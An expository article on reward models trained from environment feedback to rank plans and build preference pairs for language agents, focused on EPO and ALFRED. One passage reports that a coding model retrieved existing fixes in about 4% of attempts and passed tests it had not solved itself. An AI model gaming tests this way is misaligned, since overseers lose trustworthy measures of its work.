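# Training reward models from environment feedback to rank plans and build preference data for language agents

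## Language agents, plans and the shortage of annotated solutions

A language agent is a language model that chooses actions in an environment and reads the resulting feedback. The environment can be a simulated kitchen, a shopping website or a set of software tools. Developers often train such agents on recorded correct solutions, but many tasks have none. One way to address the shortage is to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the agent's proposed plans based on the task and the environment's feedback. Developers can use the scores to choose the best plan immediately or to build new training data for the agent. Environment Preference Optimization (EPO), which Zhao, Fu and colleagues introduced in *EPO* (2024), does the latter.

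### A washed apple in the fridge

*ALFWorld* (2020), by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, presents a simulator where agents do household chores through text commands. Its opening example is the request "Put a washed apple in the kitchen fridge". The agent receives this request and its first observation, a short description of the room with a list of the furniture it can go to. If the agent replies with a command to go to countertop 1, the simulator returns a second observation: the agent has arrived, and there are an apple and a mug on the countertop. The agent then takes the apple, goes to the sink, cleans the apple, goes to the fridge, opens it and puts the apple inside. The simulator confirms each successful command in a sentence. If a command fails, such as one to clean the apple while still at the countertop, it returns only "Nothing happens", without explaining why.

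A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt. The policy is the model that proposes the actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The policy needs the history because a single observation shows only part of the room. The inside of a closed fridge, for example, stays hidden until the agent opens it. In a language agent, the policy is the language model, and its actions are pieces of text.

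A plan for the apple can be a coarse list of subgoals: find the apple, pick it up, find the sink, clean the apple, find the fridge, put the apple in. It can also be a finer list of low-level actions, which are the smallest moves the environment accepts. ALFWorld takes its tasks from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a visual benchmark in which the agent sees camera images and has 13 low-level actions, such as moving ahead, turning, tilting the camera, and picking up, placing, opening or switching on objects. Cleaning the apple takes a single command in ALFWorld, but in ALFRED the agent has to put the apple in the sink, turn the water on and off, and pick the apple up again.

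A subgoal and a low-level action can share a name, which causes some confusion. Zhao and colleagues give the example of picking up a potato. As a low-level action, this works only when the agent is close to the potato and facing it. As a subgoal, it can start from anywhere in the room and may take many steps of walking first. Their agent uses one language model to turn the instruction into subgoals and another to turn the current subgoal into low-level actions. Both models are policies in the sense above, and a reward model can score the output of either. A candidate is any single output to be scored, whether a subgoal, an action, a whole plan or a whole trajectory.

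Such tasks are long. An ALFRED demonstration averages 50 low-level actions, and a task has about 7.5 subgoals. With 12 possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are more than 10^53 action sequences, and the random agent that Shridhar and colleagues tested completed no tasks. An untrained agent rewarded only for finishing a task will therefore learn almost nothing, because it will rarely if ever finish one.

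Six test environments come up repeatedly in experiments with such agents:

- ALFRED has household chores in 120 simulated rooms, which the agent sees through a camera.
- ALFWorld has six of ALFRED's seven types of chore in the form of a text game.
- *BabyAI* (2018), by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, is a two-dimensional grid world with 19 levels of difficulty and simple instructions, such as to put a red ball next to a box.
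- *WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen and colleagues, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request.
- *ScienceWorld* (2022), by Wang, Jansen and colleagues, is a text game in which the agent carries out experiments from an elementary-school science curriculum.
- *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, is a set of 466 questions about the real world that call for reasoning, web browsing and the use of tools.

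### Supervised fine-tuning and its appetite for solutions

An annotated solution is a correct plan or action sequence that someone, or some program, has recorded for a training task. For the apple it would consist of the request, the kitchen, and the right subgoals and actions in order. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such a solution token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the recorded solution, with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the model π to make this quantity small:

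$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.11 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded token, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a near miss, such as the mug beside the apple, or to gibberish. An expert who never goes wrong also leaves no record of how to recover from a mistake. Shridhar and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two copies of one agent in ALFWorld's text game. The first copy imitated a fixed set of expert demonstrations. The second acted for itself part of the time, while the expert supplied the right action for each situation it got into. After the same number of training episodes, both were tested in the visual simulator. The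 first copy completed 6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5% in new ones, while the second completed 19% and 10%. The agent evidently learned something from practice in the environment that it did not learn from recordings. But the second copy needed an expert available at every step of training, which was possible only because the researchers had written one as a program.

WebShop gives a fair idea of how scarce annotated solutions usually are. Yao and colleagues collected 12,087 shopping requests from crowd workers, who had only to look at a product and write a sentence or so asking for it. To collect demonstrations, they used qualification tests, recruited and trained 13 workers, and obtained just over 1,600 trajectories, or one for every seven or eight requests. BabyAI is the extreme case. Its grammar can automatically produce 2.48 × 10^19 different instructions, while Chevalier-Boisvert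 and colleagues note that imitation learning can require hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. In the grid world, these come from a hand-written bot that stands in for a human teacher, because no human would supply so many.

ALFRED, the main testing ground for EPO, only partly fits this picture. An automatic planner with complete knowledge of each room produced its 8,055 demonstrations, and the money went to crowd workers, who were paid $0.70 for each of the 25,743 descriptions they wrote. The scarcity in the EPO experiments is therefore artificial. Zhao and colleagues hid the subgoals and actions for up to 90% of the training set to imitate a developer who has many task descriptions and few demonstrations. This seems reasonable, since no planner has a complete map of a real kitchen. However, their unannotated tasks still come with an environment that the agent can explore, which would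 also cost money outside a simulator.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, call expert annotation the gold standard for fine-tuning agents. They then list what developers use in its place, which includes trajectories from a stronger language model, from several models working together, and from the agent's own exploration. With all of these, developers still have to tell the good trajectories from the bad, and a reward model is one way to do this.

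### Scores and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a candidate *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*), which is higher for better candidates. For an agent, the prompt contains the task and usually the feedback from the environment. Developers commonly build a reward model from a language model by giving it a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. They can train it on candidates labeled correct or incorrect, or on comparisons between candidates.

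A comparison takes the form of a preference pair, which is two candidates for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the kitchen, the prompt might be the apple request together with the observation that an apple and a mug are on the countertop. "Pick up the apple" would be the chosen candidate and "pick up the mug" the rejected one. Pairs are attractive because a judge need not know how to do the task. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

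The standard link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. According to this model, the probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose picking up the apple scores 2.0 and picking up the mug scores 0.5. The model then predicts that a judge will choose the apple with probability σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 0.82. Equal scores would give 0.5. To train a reward model on pairs, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose the apple, this penalty would be about 0.20. If the judge chose the mug, it would be about 1.70, and training would raise the mug's score relative to the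 apple's until the mug eventually scored higher.

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to both scores in the example changes nothing. A reward model trained only on pairs therefore has no fixed zero, and its scores for two different tasks are not comparable. The 82% is the predicted chance that one candidate will be judged better than the other, not the chance that the agent will get a clean apple into the fridge, and both candidates may be bad. A reward model trained on labels of correct and incorrect instead estimates the chance that a candidate is correct.

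### The method in four stages

EPO uses both kinds of training signal in sequence. The developers first train a reward model on the annotated tasks, with the recorded solution as the correct example and other possible outputs as incorrect ones. For the unannotated tasks, a policy already trained with SFT on the annotated ones proposes candidates, and the reward model scores each candidate using feedback from the environment. The developers then rank the candidates for each prompt and pair the top one, as the chosen candidate, with each of the others, as the rejected candidate. Finally, they fine-tune the policy on these pairs with a loss that raises the probability of the chosen candidate relative to the rejected one. In the apple task, they might train the reward model on a kitchen where the right subgoal is recorded, then use it to score candidates for a kitchen with only the request and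 a list of objects the agent has found.

For the method to work, a reward model trained on a few annotated tasks must also score reliably on the many that nobody annotated. No person checks the preference pairs from the third stage, so if the reward model wrongly scores the mug above the apple, the fourth stage will train the policy to pick up the mug.

### Where the parts came from

Learning a reward from comparisons is older than language agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, and used reinforcement learning, which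 improves a policy by trial and error, to train the agent to earn a high predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier without a human judge. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a new problem, the verifier ranked 100 fresh solutions and the system returned the top one, a selection method now called best-of-N. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times the size. *V-STaR* (2024) calls such a verifier by its later name, an outcome-supervised reward model, meaning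 that its labels come from the result of the finished attempt. A process reward model instead scores the intermediate steps.

Cobbe and colleagues found that, with a small training set, the verifier brought no benefit over plain fine-tuning. They suspected that it was fitting the particular correct answers faster than it was learning what correct reasoning looks like. A developer who turns to a reward model because annotated solutions are scarce may therefore have too few to train it. The result is only a warning, because the number of solutions needed will differ between school mathematics and household chores.

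Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, simplified training on preference pairs. Until then, developers usually fit a reward model to the pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it, which required training several models and had a reputation for instability. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, relative to a fixed reference model, with a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. This makes the reward model unnecessary when the pairs come from human judges. A year later, EPO used a reward model to produce the pairs for tasks with neither a human judge nor a recorded solution.

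Li and colleagues report that language agents were traditionally trained by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's trajectories, but that recent work increasingly uses reinforcement learning. In this approach, the agent acts in the environment and learns from the rewards it receives.

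## What environment feedback is and the roles it plays

Environment feedback is everything an environment returns to an agent as a result of the environment's state and the agent's actions. It can include a reward, but it also includes the room descriptions, confirmations and failure messages in the apple task. If someone moved the apple to the table before the agent arrived, the feedback would change, regardless of what anyone thought of the plan.

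Human preference, by contrast, depends on the judge's opinion of the candidates. People can judge things that no simulator measures, such as whether a robot moves around the kitchen in an alarming way. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes human preference data as expensive and prone to biases such as sycophancy, and *RLBFF* (2025) notes that people usually judge without explicit criteria. Automatic checks are more precise but cover little beyond correctness.

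Judgements from another model are cheaper to collect than judgements from people. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) asked a language model which of two observations showed more progress towards a goal, and trained a reward model on its answers. In one test, a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the environment gave a single point for reaching the goal, while the learned reward also gave credit for picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained on the learned reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the environment's reward. A model's judgements can therefore be a better training signal than the environment's reward, but they are still guesses about the environment, and language models did rather badly when Klissarov and colleagues asked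 them which of two observations would follow an action.

The boundary between environment feedback and a model's opinion is not always clear. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) counts a person's answers to a robot's questions as environment feedback. In *LaGEA* (2025), a vision-language model looks at selected frames from a robot's attempt and writes feedback with error codes, such as one for handling the wrong object. The frames are environment feedback, but the error code is the model's opinion of them. An object detector's output is also partly opinion, since the detector is a trained model, but it concerns only what is in view. The most useful place to draw the line seems to be between reporting what is in view and judging whether the agent acted well.

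### From observations to final scores

ALFWorld's observations are already text. In ALFRED, an object detector can turn the camera image into a list of labels (apple, mug), and a captioning model can turn it into a sentence (an apple next to a mug on a counter).

After the agent attempts an action, the environment can also return a success flag, which is true if the action worked and false otherwise. ALFRED runs on AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms built by the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's documentation, every action returns this flag, and a failed action also returns an error message with the reason. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) describes an ALFRED agent that infers success from a change in the camera image instead of using the flag. A real kitchen provides neither a flag nor an error message. Developers can train a detector for real robots on examples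 of successes and failures, but the feedback then depends on a model's judgement again.

A success flag covers only one action, which later events can undo. Huang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that moved blocks while random disturbances interfered. When the planner knew only which objects were present, it put the blocks into bowls of matching colours in 56% of 50 attempts. Adding a success flag for the latest action raised this to 70%. Adding a description of the subgoals completed so far, in place of the flag, raised it to 82%. The difference matters most in cases such as the arm knocking over a tower that it built correctly. But when the task was to put all the blocks into one bowl, adding the flag lowered success from 52% to 46%.

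Error messages contain more information than a flag, but the extra information helps only if the model uses it. Almost every agent framework copies the failed action word for word into the transcript, followed by the error, on the assumption that the model will then avoid that action. However, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models tend to repeat the call that just failed.

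For software agents, the usual feedback on finished work is a test result. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built programming tasks from real code changes on GitHub, each with a set of tests that returns pass or fail. They accepted the tests only if the faulty code failed them and the repaired code passed. This check excludes useless tests, but an incorrect solution can still pass (a false positive) and a correct one can still fail (a false negative).

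A final task score arrives only when the attempt is over. According to *R³L* (2026), ALFWorld gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, WebShop can give the share of requested product attributes that the purchase matches, and ScienceWorld the share of subgoals completed. ALFRED compares the state of the room with a list of goal conditions. The task of putting a clean pan on the countertop has three: a pan is clean, a pan is on the countertop, and a clean pan is on the countertop. An agent that puts a dirty pan there meets one of the three but still fails the task. A score of 0 after a 50-step attempt doesn't show which action was at fault. A success flag does identify the action that failed, but it has no connection to the task.

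### How EPO turns a room into text

The reward model and both policies in EPO are language models, so all feedback to them has to be text. To collect it, Zhao and colleagues have the agent explore each room before it plans. The agent visits as many view-points as possible, each defined by its two grid coordinates, the direction it faces, and the angle of its camera. At each view-point, it runs an object detector on the camera image and tries to interact with the objects it finds. When an interaction succeeds, the agent adds the object's name to a list and records the view-point.

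The list of names from the exploration becomes part of the prompt for choosing subgoals, and the recorded viewpoints become a map. If the next subgoal is to pick up the apple, the agent looks up a position from which it has already handled the apple and walks there. The method takes only the success flag and the agent's inventory from the simulator's internal data, not the locations of objects, which a robot could not look up.

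At viewpoints where interaction is possible, the captioning model BLIP-2 also describes the image in a sentence. Zhao and colleagues tried giving BLIP-2 additional text along with the image and saw no clear benefit. In the apple kitchen, the prompt for the subgoal policy might contain the request, a list such as "apple, mug, sink, fridge", and a caption about a countertop. Both the list and the captions improved subgoal prediction in their experiments, but the list helped more. For the low-level policy, a true flag becomes the words "action successful".

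This rendering is easy for a language model to use, but it lists only objects' names, without their colour, position or state, so "drawer" is the same entry whether the drawer is open or shut. Relying on exploration is also a substantial assumption. Zhao and colleagues left the exploration module out of their public code, which makes it hard for others to measure how many resources it uses. Some interactions are also irreversible. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that slices the only apple in a room when the task requires a whole one. A developer can reset a simulated room after exploration, but can't undo the slicing in a real kitchen.

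### Evidence, label and check

The same feedback can play three roles in training a reward model. It can be evidence, which is part of the input the model uses to compute a score. It can be a label, which the model learns to predict. It can also be a check, when a developer carries out the candidate that the model scored highest and compares the result with that score.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate two uses of environment feedback with a coding agent. The agent runs its tests, uses the error messages to revise its code, and tries again with its parameters unchanged. Developers can later sort the same attempts into successes and failures and fine-tune the model on them, which changes its behaviour on every future task.

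In EPO's general formula, the estimated reward is

$$\hat{r} = R_\rho(F, T, P)$$

where *R* is the reward model with parameters *ρ*, *F* is the feedback as text, *T* is the task input and *P* is the proposed subgoal or action. Everything inside the brackets is evidence. The formula does not specify where the labels come from, and here EPO treats its two levels differently.

The labels for subgoals come from annotated solutions, which determine that the apple is right and the mug is wrong. The environment supplies only the information that both objects are there.

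For low-level actions, the labels come from the environment. The agent tries different pose changes and interactions until the intended action succeeds. Zhao and colleagues record the actions that led to success as correct examples and the unsuccessful ones as incorrect. This requires no annotator, so the number of labels depends on how long the agent can keep trying. The low-level policy also receives the result of its previous action as input, so the same result can be the label for one action and evidence for the next. When the reward model scores an action, its input must exclude that action's result, or the model would only have to copy it.

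This division seems sensible. A success flag is nearly enough to determine whether an agent can pick up an apple from where it stands. It is a poor guide to whether the request calls for picking up the apple, which an annotated solution shows directly. The drawback is that subgoal labels remain as scarce as the annotations.

Evidence also needs interpretation, and models often misinterpret it. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language agents saw the observations from their failed attempts, but no verdicts, and wrote down lessons for later. In ALFWorld, about 30% of the lessons from one version of the agent treated something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 21% did. Revealing the verdicts helped the agents understand their failures but brought only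 limited gains on new tasks. These agents write notes rather than train a reward model, but a reward model faces the same difficulty when its input contains observations and it has few labels.

EPO turns scores directly into preference pairs without executing the winning candidate, so it does not use feedback to check individual verdicts. Some later methods do execute the winner. The final ALFRED score tests the trained policy as a whole, but a policy can score well even if many of the pairs were wrong. Even when developers run a check, it is useful only if it changes something. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 papers on agents that use language to act in physical or simulated surroundings. In 76 papers, the researchers checked the language against the environment in some way, but in only 30 did an observed outcome lead to a revision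 that changed a later decision.

### When the wrong object gives the right signal

In an ALFRED example from *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the instruction is to take a tennis racket from between two beds, but the agent looks for a baseball bat. The command to find the bat executes without an error, so a reward model trained on success flags would learn that the action was correct. EPO avoids this mistake for subgoals because the annotated solution names the racket. But if the subgoal policy proposes the bat on an unannotated task, low-level actions towards the bat that execute without an error will still count as successes.

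An agent can also act on the wrong object because of how ALFRED handles selection. The agent marks an area of the image, and the simulator acts on the object whose outline overlaps best with that area. A badly drawn mark could therefore pick up the mug when the agent meant to take the apple, and the simulator would still report success. The inventory would expose this error, but if it lists only "apple", it would not show which of two differently coloured apples the agent took. Inoue and Ohashi (2022), in *Prompter*, describe this weakness in their own ALFRED agent, which keeps only object names and picks an instance at random. Most ALFRED tasks accept any instance, so their final scores do not reveal the error either.

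### When a correct plan fails

Suppose the agent has to fetch a pen from a closed drawer. Picking up the pen is the correct subgoal, but the action fails until the agent opens the drawer. Actions can also fail because of distance. In AI2-THOR, an object counts as visible only if it is in the camera's view, unobstructed, and by default within 1.5 metres of the agent, so a mug across the room can appear clearly in the image and still be out of reach. A sponge behind a glass shower door counts as visible, but trying to pick it up returns an error. Even opening a door or drawer can fail if it hits another object on the way.

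Such cases are common. Min and colleagues found that 16% of their agent's failures in unfamiliar rooms came from objects inside closed containers. Another 9% came from failed interactions, where the object was too far away, out of view or badly outlined.

The failure label is accurate for one action in one situation, since the agent cannot pick up the pen while the drawer is shut. Applied to the plan, however, the label would wrongly mark "Pick up the pen" as incorrect. EPO tries different poses and interactions, which helps separate a failed action from a bad plan as long as the agent eventually finds something that works. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a fixed program fails because it tries to put an object down from too far away, while the EPO-trained policy first adjusts its position. The failure flag alone does not distinguish a closed drawer from excessive distance or an impossible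 request. The simulator's error message could, but EPO does not use it. Checking a verdict by execution has the same weakness, because it may overturn a correct verdict when the agent merely stood in the wrong place.

### When the detector misses the object

If the detector overlooks a salt shaker, the agent will not try to pick it up, and the salt shaker will not appear in EPO's list. A reward model that has learned to favour listed objects may then give the correct subgoal a lower score. The list is much better evidence that an object is present than that it is absent, because an unlisted object may be outside the room, shut in a cupboard, or missed by the detector.

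Object detection was a major limit for ALFRED agents before EPO. Min and colleagues attribute 26% of their agent's failures in unfamiliar rooms to objects it did not find. When the agent was given perfect outlines of the objects in each image, its success rate rose from 20% to 29%. Inoue and Ohashi's agent improved from 50% to 70% when given both perfect outlines and perfect distances. It had particular trouble with small objects, such as salt shakers, and with refrigerators seen from close up. *Tools Fail* (2024) describes how such errors reach the action planner without any sign that something is missing.

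Captions can be wrong too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, found that GPT-4o often described scenes inaccurately in tasks with a robot arm. They replaced its descriptions with ones generated from the simulator's internal data, which isn't possible outside a simulator. EPO's subgoal labels partly remedy such errors because they do not depend on the detector. If the training set contains correct subgoals whose objects are missing from the detector's list, the reward model can in principle learn how much to rely on the list. Low-level actions have no such correction, because an agent that never notices the salt shaker collects no labels for it.

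### When the wrong method earns the score

A final score usually depends only on the end state. In ALFWorld, an agent could open every cupboard in the kitchen before looking on the countertop, then wash the apple, put it in the fridge, and still score 1. If the developers label every step with that score, the needless searching will count as correct. The score is a sound check on whether the apple is clean and in the fridge, but not on whether the plan was a good one.

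The problem is more serious in programming, where an agent can sometimes find an existing solution. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its models and found that it had retrieved such a solution in about 4% of them. Those 4% passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The tests check only the finished code, so a copied fix gets the same result as an original one. To tell them apart, the Qwen Team had to monitor the whole trajectory, including the commands the agent ran and the files it opened.

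## Training a reward model on correct and incorrect plans

Developers need both correct and incorrect plans to train a reward model on labels. Annotated solutions supply only correct plans, so the incorrect ones, usually called negatives, must come from another source. The meaning of the trained model's scores depends heavily on that source.

### The scorer and its input

EPO's reward model, *R*(*F*, *T*, *P*), scores a proposed answer *P* given the feedback *F* and the task input *T*. For a subgoal, *T* is the overall instruction plus an everyday-language description of the current step, such as "find the apple", and *P* is an action type with an object. Zhao and colleagues chose this fixed form partly because two answers in this form are easier to compare than two free sentences. For a low-level action, *T* is the current subgoal plus the actions the agent has already taken towards it,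 and *P* is the next action.

The reward model starts from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is also used as the policy at both levels. Zhao and colleagues added a classification head, a final layer that returns a score instead of the next word. The logistic function can turn this score into a number *s* between 0 and 1. They adjusted only a small share of the model's weights. This is probably enough because the model learned what apples and cups are in its general training, and now has to learn only which answer fits which request.

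Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Genie*, built a similar scorer for agents that operate phone apps, but kept the ordinary output layer. They added two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and trained the model to produce the right one. The model was more accurate when its input included earlier screenshots. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model misses correct actions or accepts incorrect ones, was 61.3 with only the current screenshot, 72.4 after adding one earlier screenshot and 79.6 after adding five. In one of their examples, the agent has to copy a headline from a news app into a notes app, and judging the typed text requires having seen the news app. EPO's subgoal scorer has no such history, but its input includes ALFRED's step-by-step descriptions, which specify the next part of the task.

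### Cross-entropy and the pairwise loss

Zhao and colleagues trained the reward model with cross-entropy on single candidates. If the label *c* is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[c \log s + (1-c)\log(1-s)\big]$$

An incorrect candidate adds about 0.36 to the loss if it scores 0.3 and about 1.61 if it scores 0.8. Training therefore pushes each score towards its label, and the trained model's score estimates the probability that a candidate is correct, at least for candidates like those in the training set.

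Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, used the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss instead. Their reward model scores whole trajectories. For an instruction *x*, a trajectory *h*⁺ that fulfils it and a trajectory *h*⁻ that does not, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,h^+) - R(x,h^-)\big)$$

Because only the difference counts, a single score has no meaning except in comparison with another score for the same instruction.

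Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to choose among candidates only has to put them in the right order, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to the pairwise loss. EPO uses its scores only to rank candidates for the same prompt, so either loss could work. A probability of correctness would be more useful than a ranking for discarding prompts where even the best candidate is probably wrong, but EPO has no threshold for doing this.

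### The apple, the cup and two negatives

Zhao and colleagues explain their training data with an example. The feedback is "there exists a cup and an apple on the counter", and the instruction is to "pick up the red apple on the left side of the cup". The annotated answer, "Pick up object apple", becomes the positive example, with label 1. A program then makes two negatives by replacing one part of the answer at a time with a random incorrect value:

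| Proposed answer | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up object apple | nothing | 1 |
| Pick up object cup | the object | 0 |
| Heat object apple | the action type | 0 |

The feedback and the instruction are the same in all three rows. Both include the word "cup", so the model cannot reject "Pick up object cup" by checking whether the word appears in its input. It has to learn that the cup in the instruction only specifies where the apple is.

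This procedure requires no annotation beyond the correct answer, and it triples the number of examples. ALFRED's training set has 21,023 instructions with about 7.5 subgoals each. Zhao and colleagues kept the annotations for only 10% of the data, which would have left roughly 16,000 annotated subgoals, enough for about 47,000 labelled examples. This partly addresses the worry that a developer with few annotated solutions cannot train a reward model, though the extra examples add no new information about what is correct.

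For low-level actions, where the negatives are the agent's own failed attempts, there is no fixed number of them per positive.

### What the score estimates

It is possible to work out exactly which score the cross-entropy loss favours. Consider all the training examples with the same feedback *F* and task input *T*. Let *p*(*P*) be the proportion of the positives in which the answer is *P*, and *q*(*P*) the same proportion for the negatives. There are two negatives for every positive, so the average loss per annotated subgoal is

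$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_P \big[\,p(P)\log s(P) + 2q(P)\log(1-s(P))\,\big]$$

A sufficiently flexible model can choose the score for each answer separately. Setting the derivative with respect to *s*(*P*) to zero gives

$$-\frac{p}{s} + \frac{2q}{1-s} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^* = \frac{p}{p+2q}$$

In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) analyze a loss with *K* negatives per positive. The same formula, with *K* in place of 2, follows from their analysis.

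An answer that is equally common among positives and negatives therefore scores one third, and an answer scores above one half only if *p* is more than twice *q*. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every answer, but the distribution of the negatives, *q*, can affect it greatly.

Suppose the instruction is only "pick up the thing on the left", and the list of objects has an apple and a cup but not their positions. The model cannot tell which object is meant. Among the annotated tasks with this text, the apple is correct in 80% and the cup in 20%. ALFRED's low-level actions have 82 object types, and suppose subgoals have the same ones. If the program draws the incorrect object from the 81 types other than the correct one, it will pick the cup in one in 81 of the tasks where the apple is correct. The cup is then the incorrect object in 0.8/81, or about 0.01,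 of all the tasks with this text, and its best score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.95. If the program draws only from the two objects on the list, it will pick the cup every time the apple is correct, and the cup's best score falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.2.

| Where the incorrect object comes from | Score for the apple | Score for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 object types | 0.997 | 0.95 |
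| The two objects on the list | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An answer that is right one time in five scores 0.95 with the first method, while the second method's scores happen to equal the true proportions. Zhao and colleagues write that they pick the wrong answer at random from the possible outputs. This could describe either method, so it is not safe to read EPO's scores as probabilities of success.

Both methods rank the apple first here, but in other cases the order can be wrong. There are only 11 other action types but 81 other object types, so any particular wrong action appears as a negative about seven times as often as any particular wrong object. Suppose that, for some ambiguous text, the annotated answer is "pick up the apple" in 35% of tasks, "slice the apple" in 35%, and "pick up the cup" in 30%. When negatives are drawn from all the types, the best scores for these answers are about 0.91,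 0.92 and 0.99. The least likely answer ranks first because it seldom appears as a negative. Three-way near-ties like this are probably rare in ALFRED, where the step description usually makes the answer clear, but they will be more common with vaguer instructions.

The pairwise loss does not remove the problem. If developers draw the positive and the negative independently, the probability that A is the positive in a pair of A and B is

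$$\frac{p(A)\,q(B)}{p(A)\,q(B)+p(B)\,q(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(A)}{q(A)} - \log\frac{p(B)}{q(B)}\right)$$

The best pairwise score is therefore log(*p*/*q*) plus a constant that can differ from task to task. Cross-entropy gives the same ratio but fixes the constant. Ma and Collins correct for *q* by including the known distribution of the negatives in the loss. This is harder in EPO, because the negatives for each subgoal depend on its annotated answer.

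The program also never draws some answers, and the loss is the same whatever score the model assigns them. With 12 action types and 82 object types, there are 984 possible answers. For any annotated answer, 92 of the others differ from it in one part and 891 differ in both. EPO's negatives always keep one part correct, so training hardly ever includes an answer from the larger group, such as "heat the cup" in the example above. For an answer that is never drawn, *p* and *q* are both zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Ma and Collins's proofs exclude this case by assuming that every possible answer has some chance of being drawn.

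The score for "heat the cup" will probably be low, because the model has learned to penalize both "heat" and "cup" here, but the training doesn't guarantee a low score. How much this matters depends on which candidates the developers later score. Zhao and colleagues mention outputs of the fine-tuned policy "or other possible outputs". The fine-tuned policy should seldom get both parts wrong. If the developers instead scored all 984 answers, about nine in ten would be of a kind the model had not trained on, and a single accidental high score could put a nonsensical answer at the top of the ranking. Adding a third negative with both parts changed would be a simple precaution.

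### Correct plans with the wrong label

A false negative here is a correct plan labeled "incorrect". Suppose the agent has to slice a tomato, the kitchen has two suitable knives of different types, and the annotated solution names one of them. If the program swaps in the other, the model will learn that a correct subgoal is wrong.

With 81 other object types, this happens in only about 1% of draws. It hardly matters if different annotated solutions use different knives. With an even split, both knives have a best score of 0.99. But if the annotated solutions always use the same knife, the other has *p* = 0, and its best score is zero however rarely it appears as a negative. Variety among the annotated solutions is therefore a better protection than a low rate of false negatives. ALFRED may have little of this variety, because an automatic planner produced all its demonstrations and may well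 solve similar tasks in similar ways. The reward model would then learn patterns specific to the planner along with the requirements of the task.

The step descriptions again reduce the problem for EPO. If the input contained only the overall request to put a washed apple in the fridge, opening the fridge first and finding the apple first could both be reasonable, but one would be marked wrong. Adding the description "find the apple" usually leaves only one right answer.

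Phone apps leave more room for alternatives. Xiao and colleagues compared each action their agent proposed with the annotated one. They counted a proposal as correct only if it was the same type of action, any tap fell within the right element on the screen, and any typed text had the same meaning. If the annotation used the menu to reach a settings page, an agent that used the search bar would fail this test, although it might finish the task. Labels based on an attempt's outcome avoid this particular error.

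### Easy and hard negatives

*MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), which describes another reward model for agents that operate apps, grades negatives by how hard they are to recognise. Easy negatives have a plainly wrong intention, moderate ones do not fit the instruction or belong to a different task, and hard ones look plausible on the screen but break a rule for correct operation.

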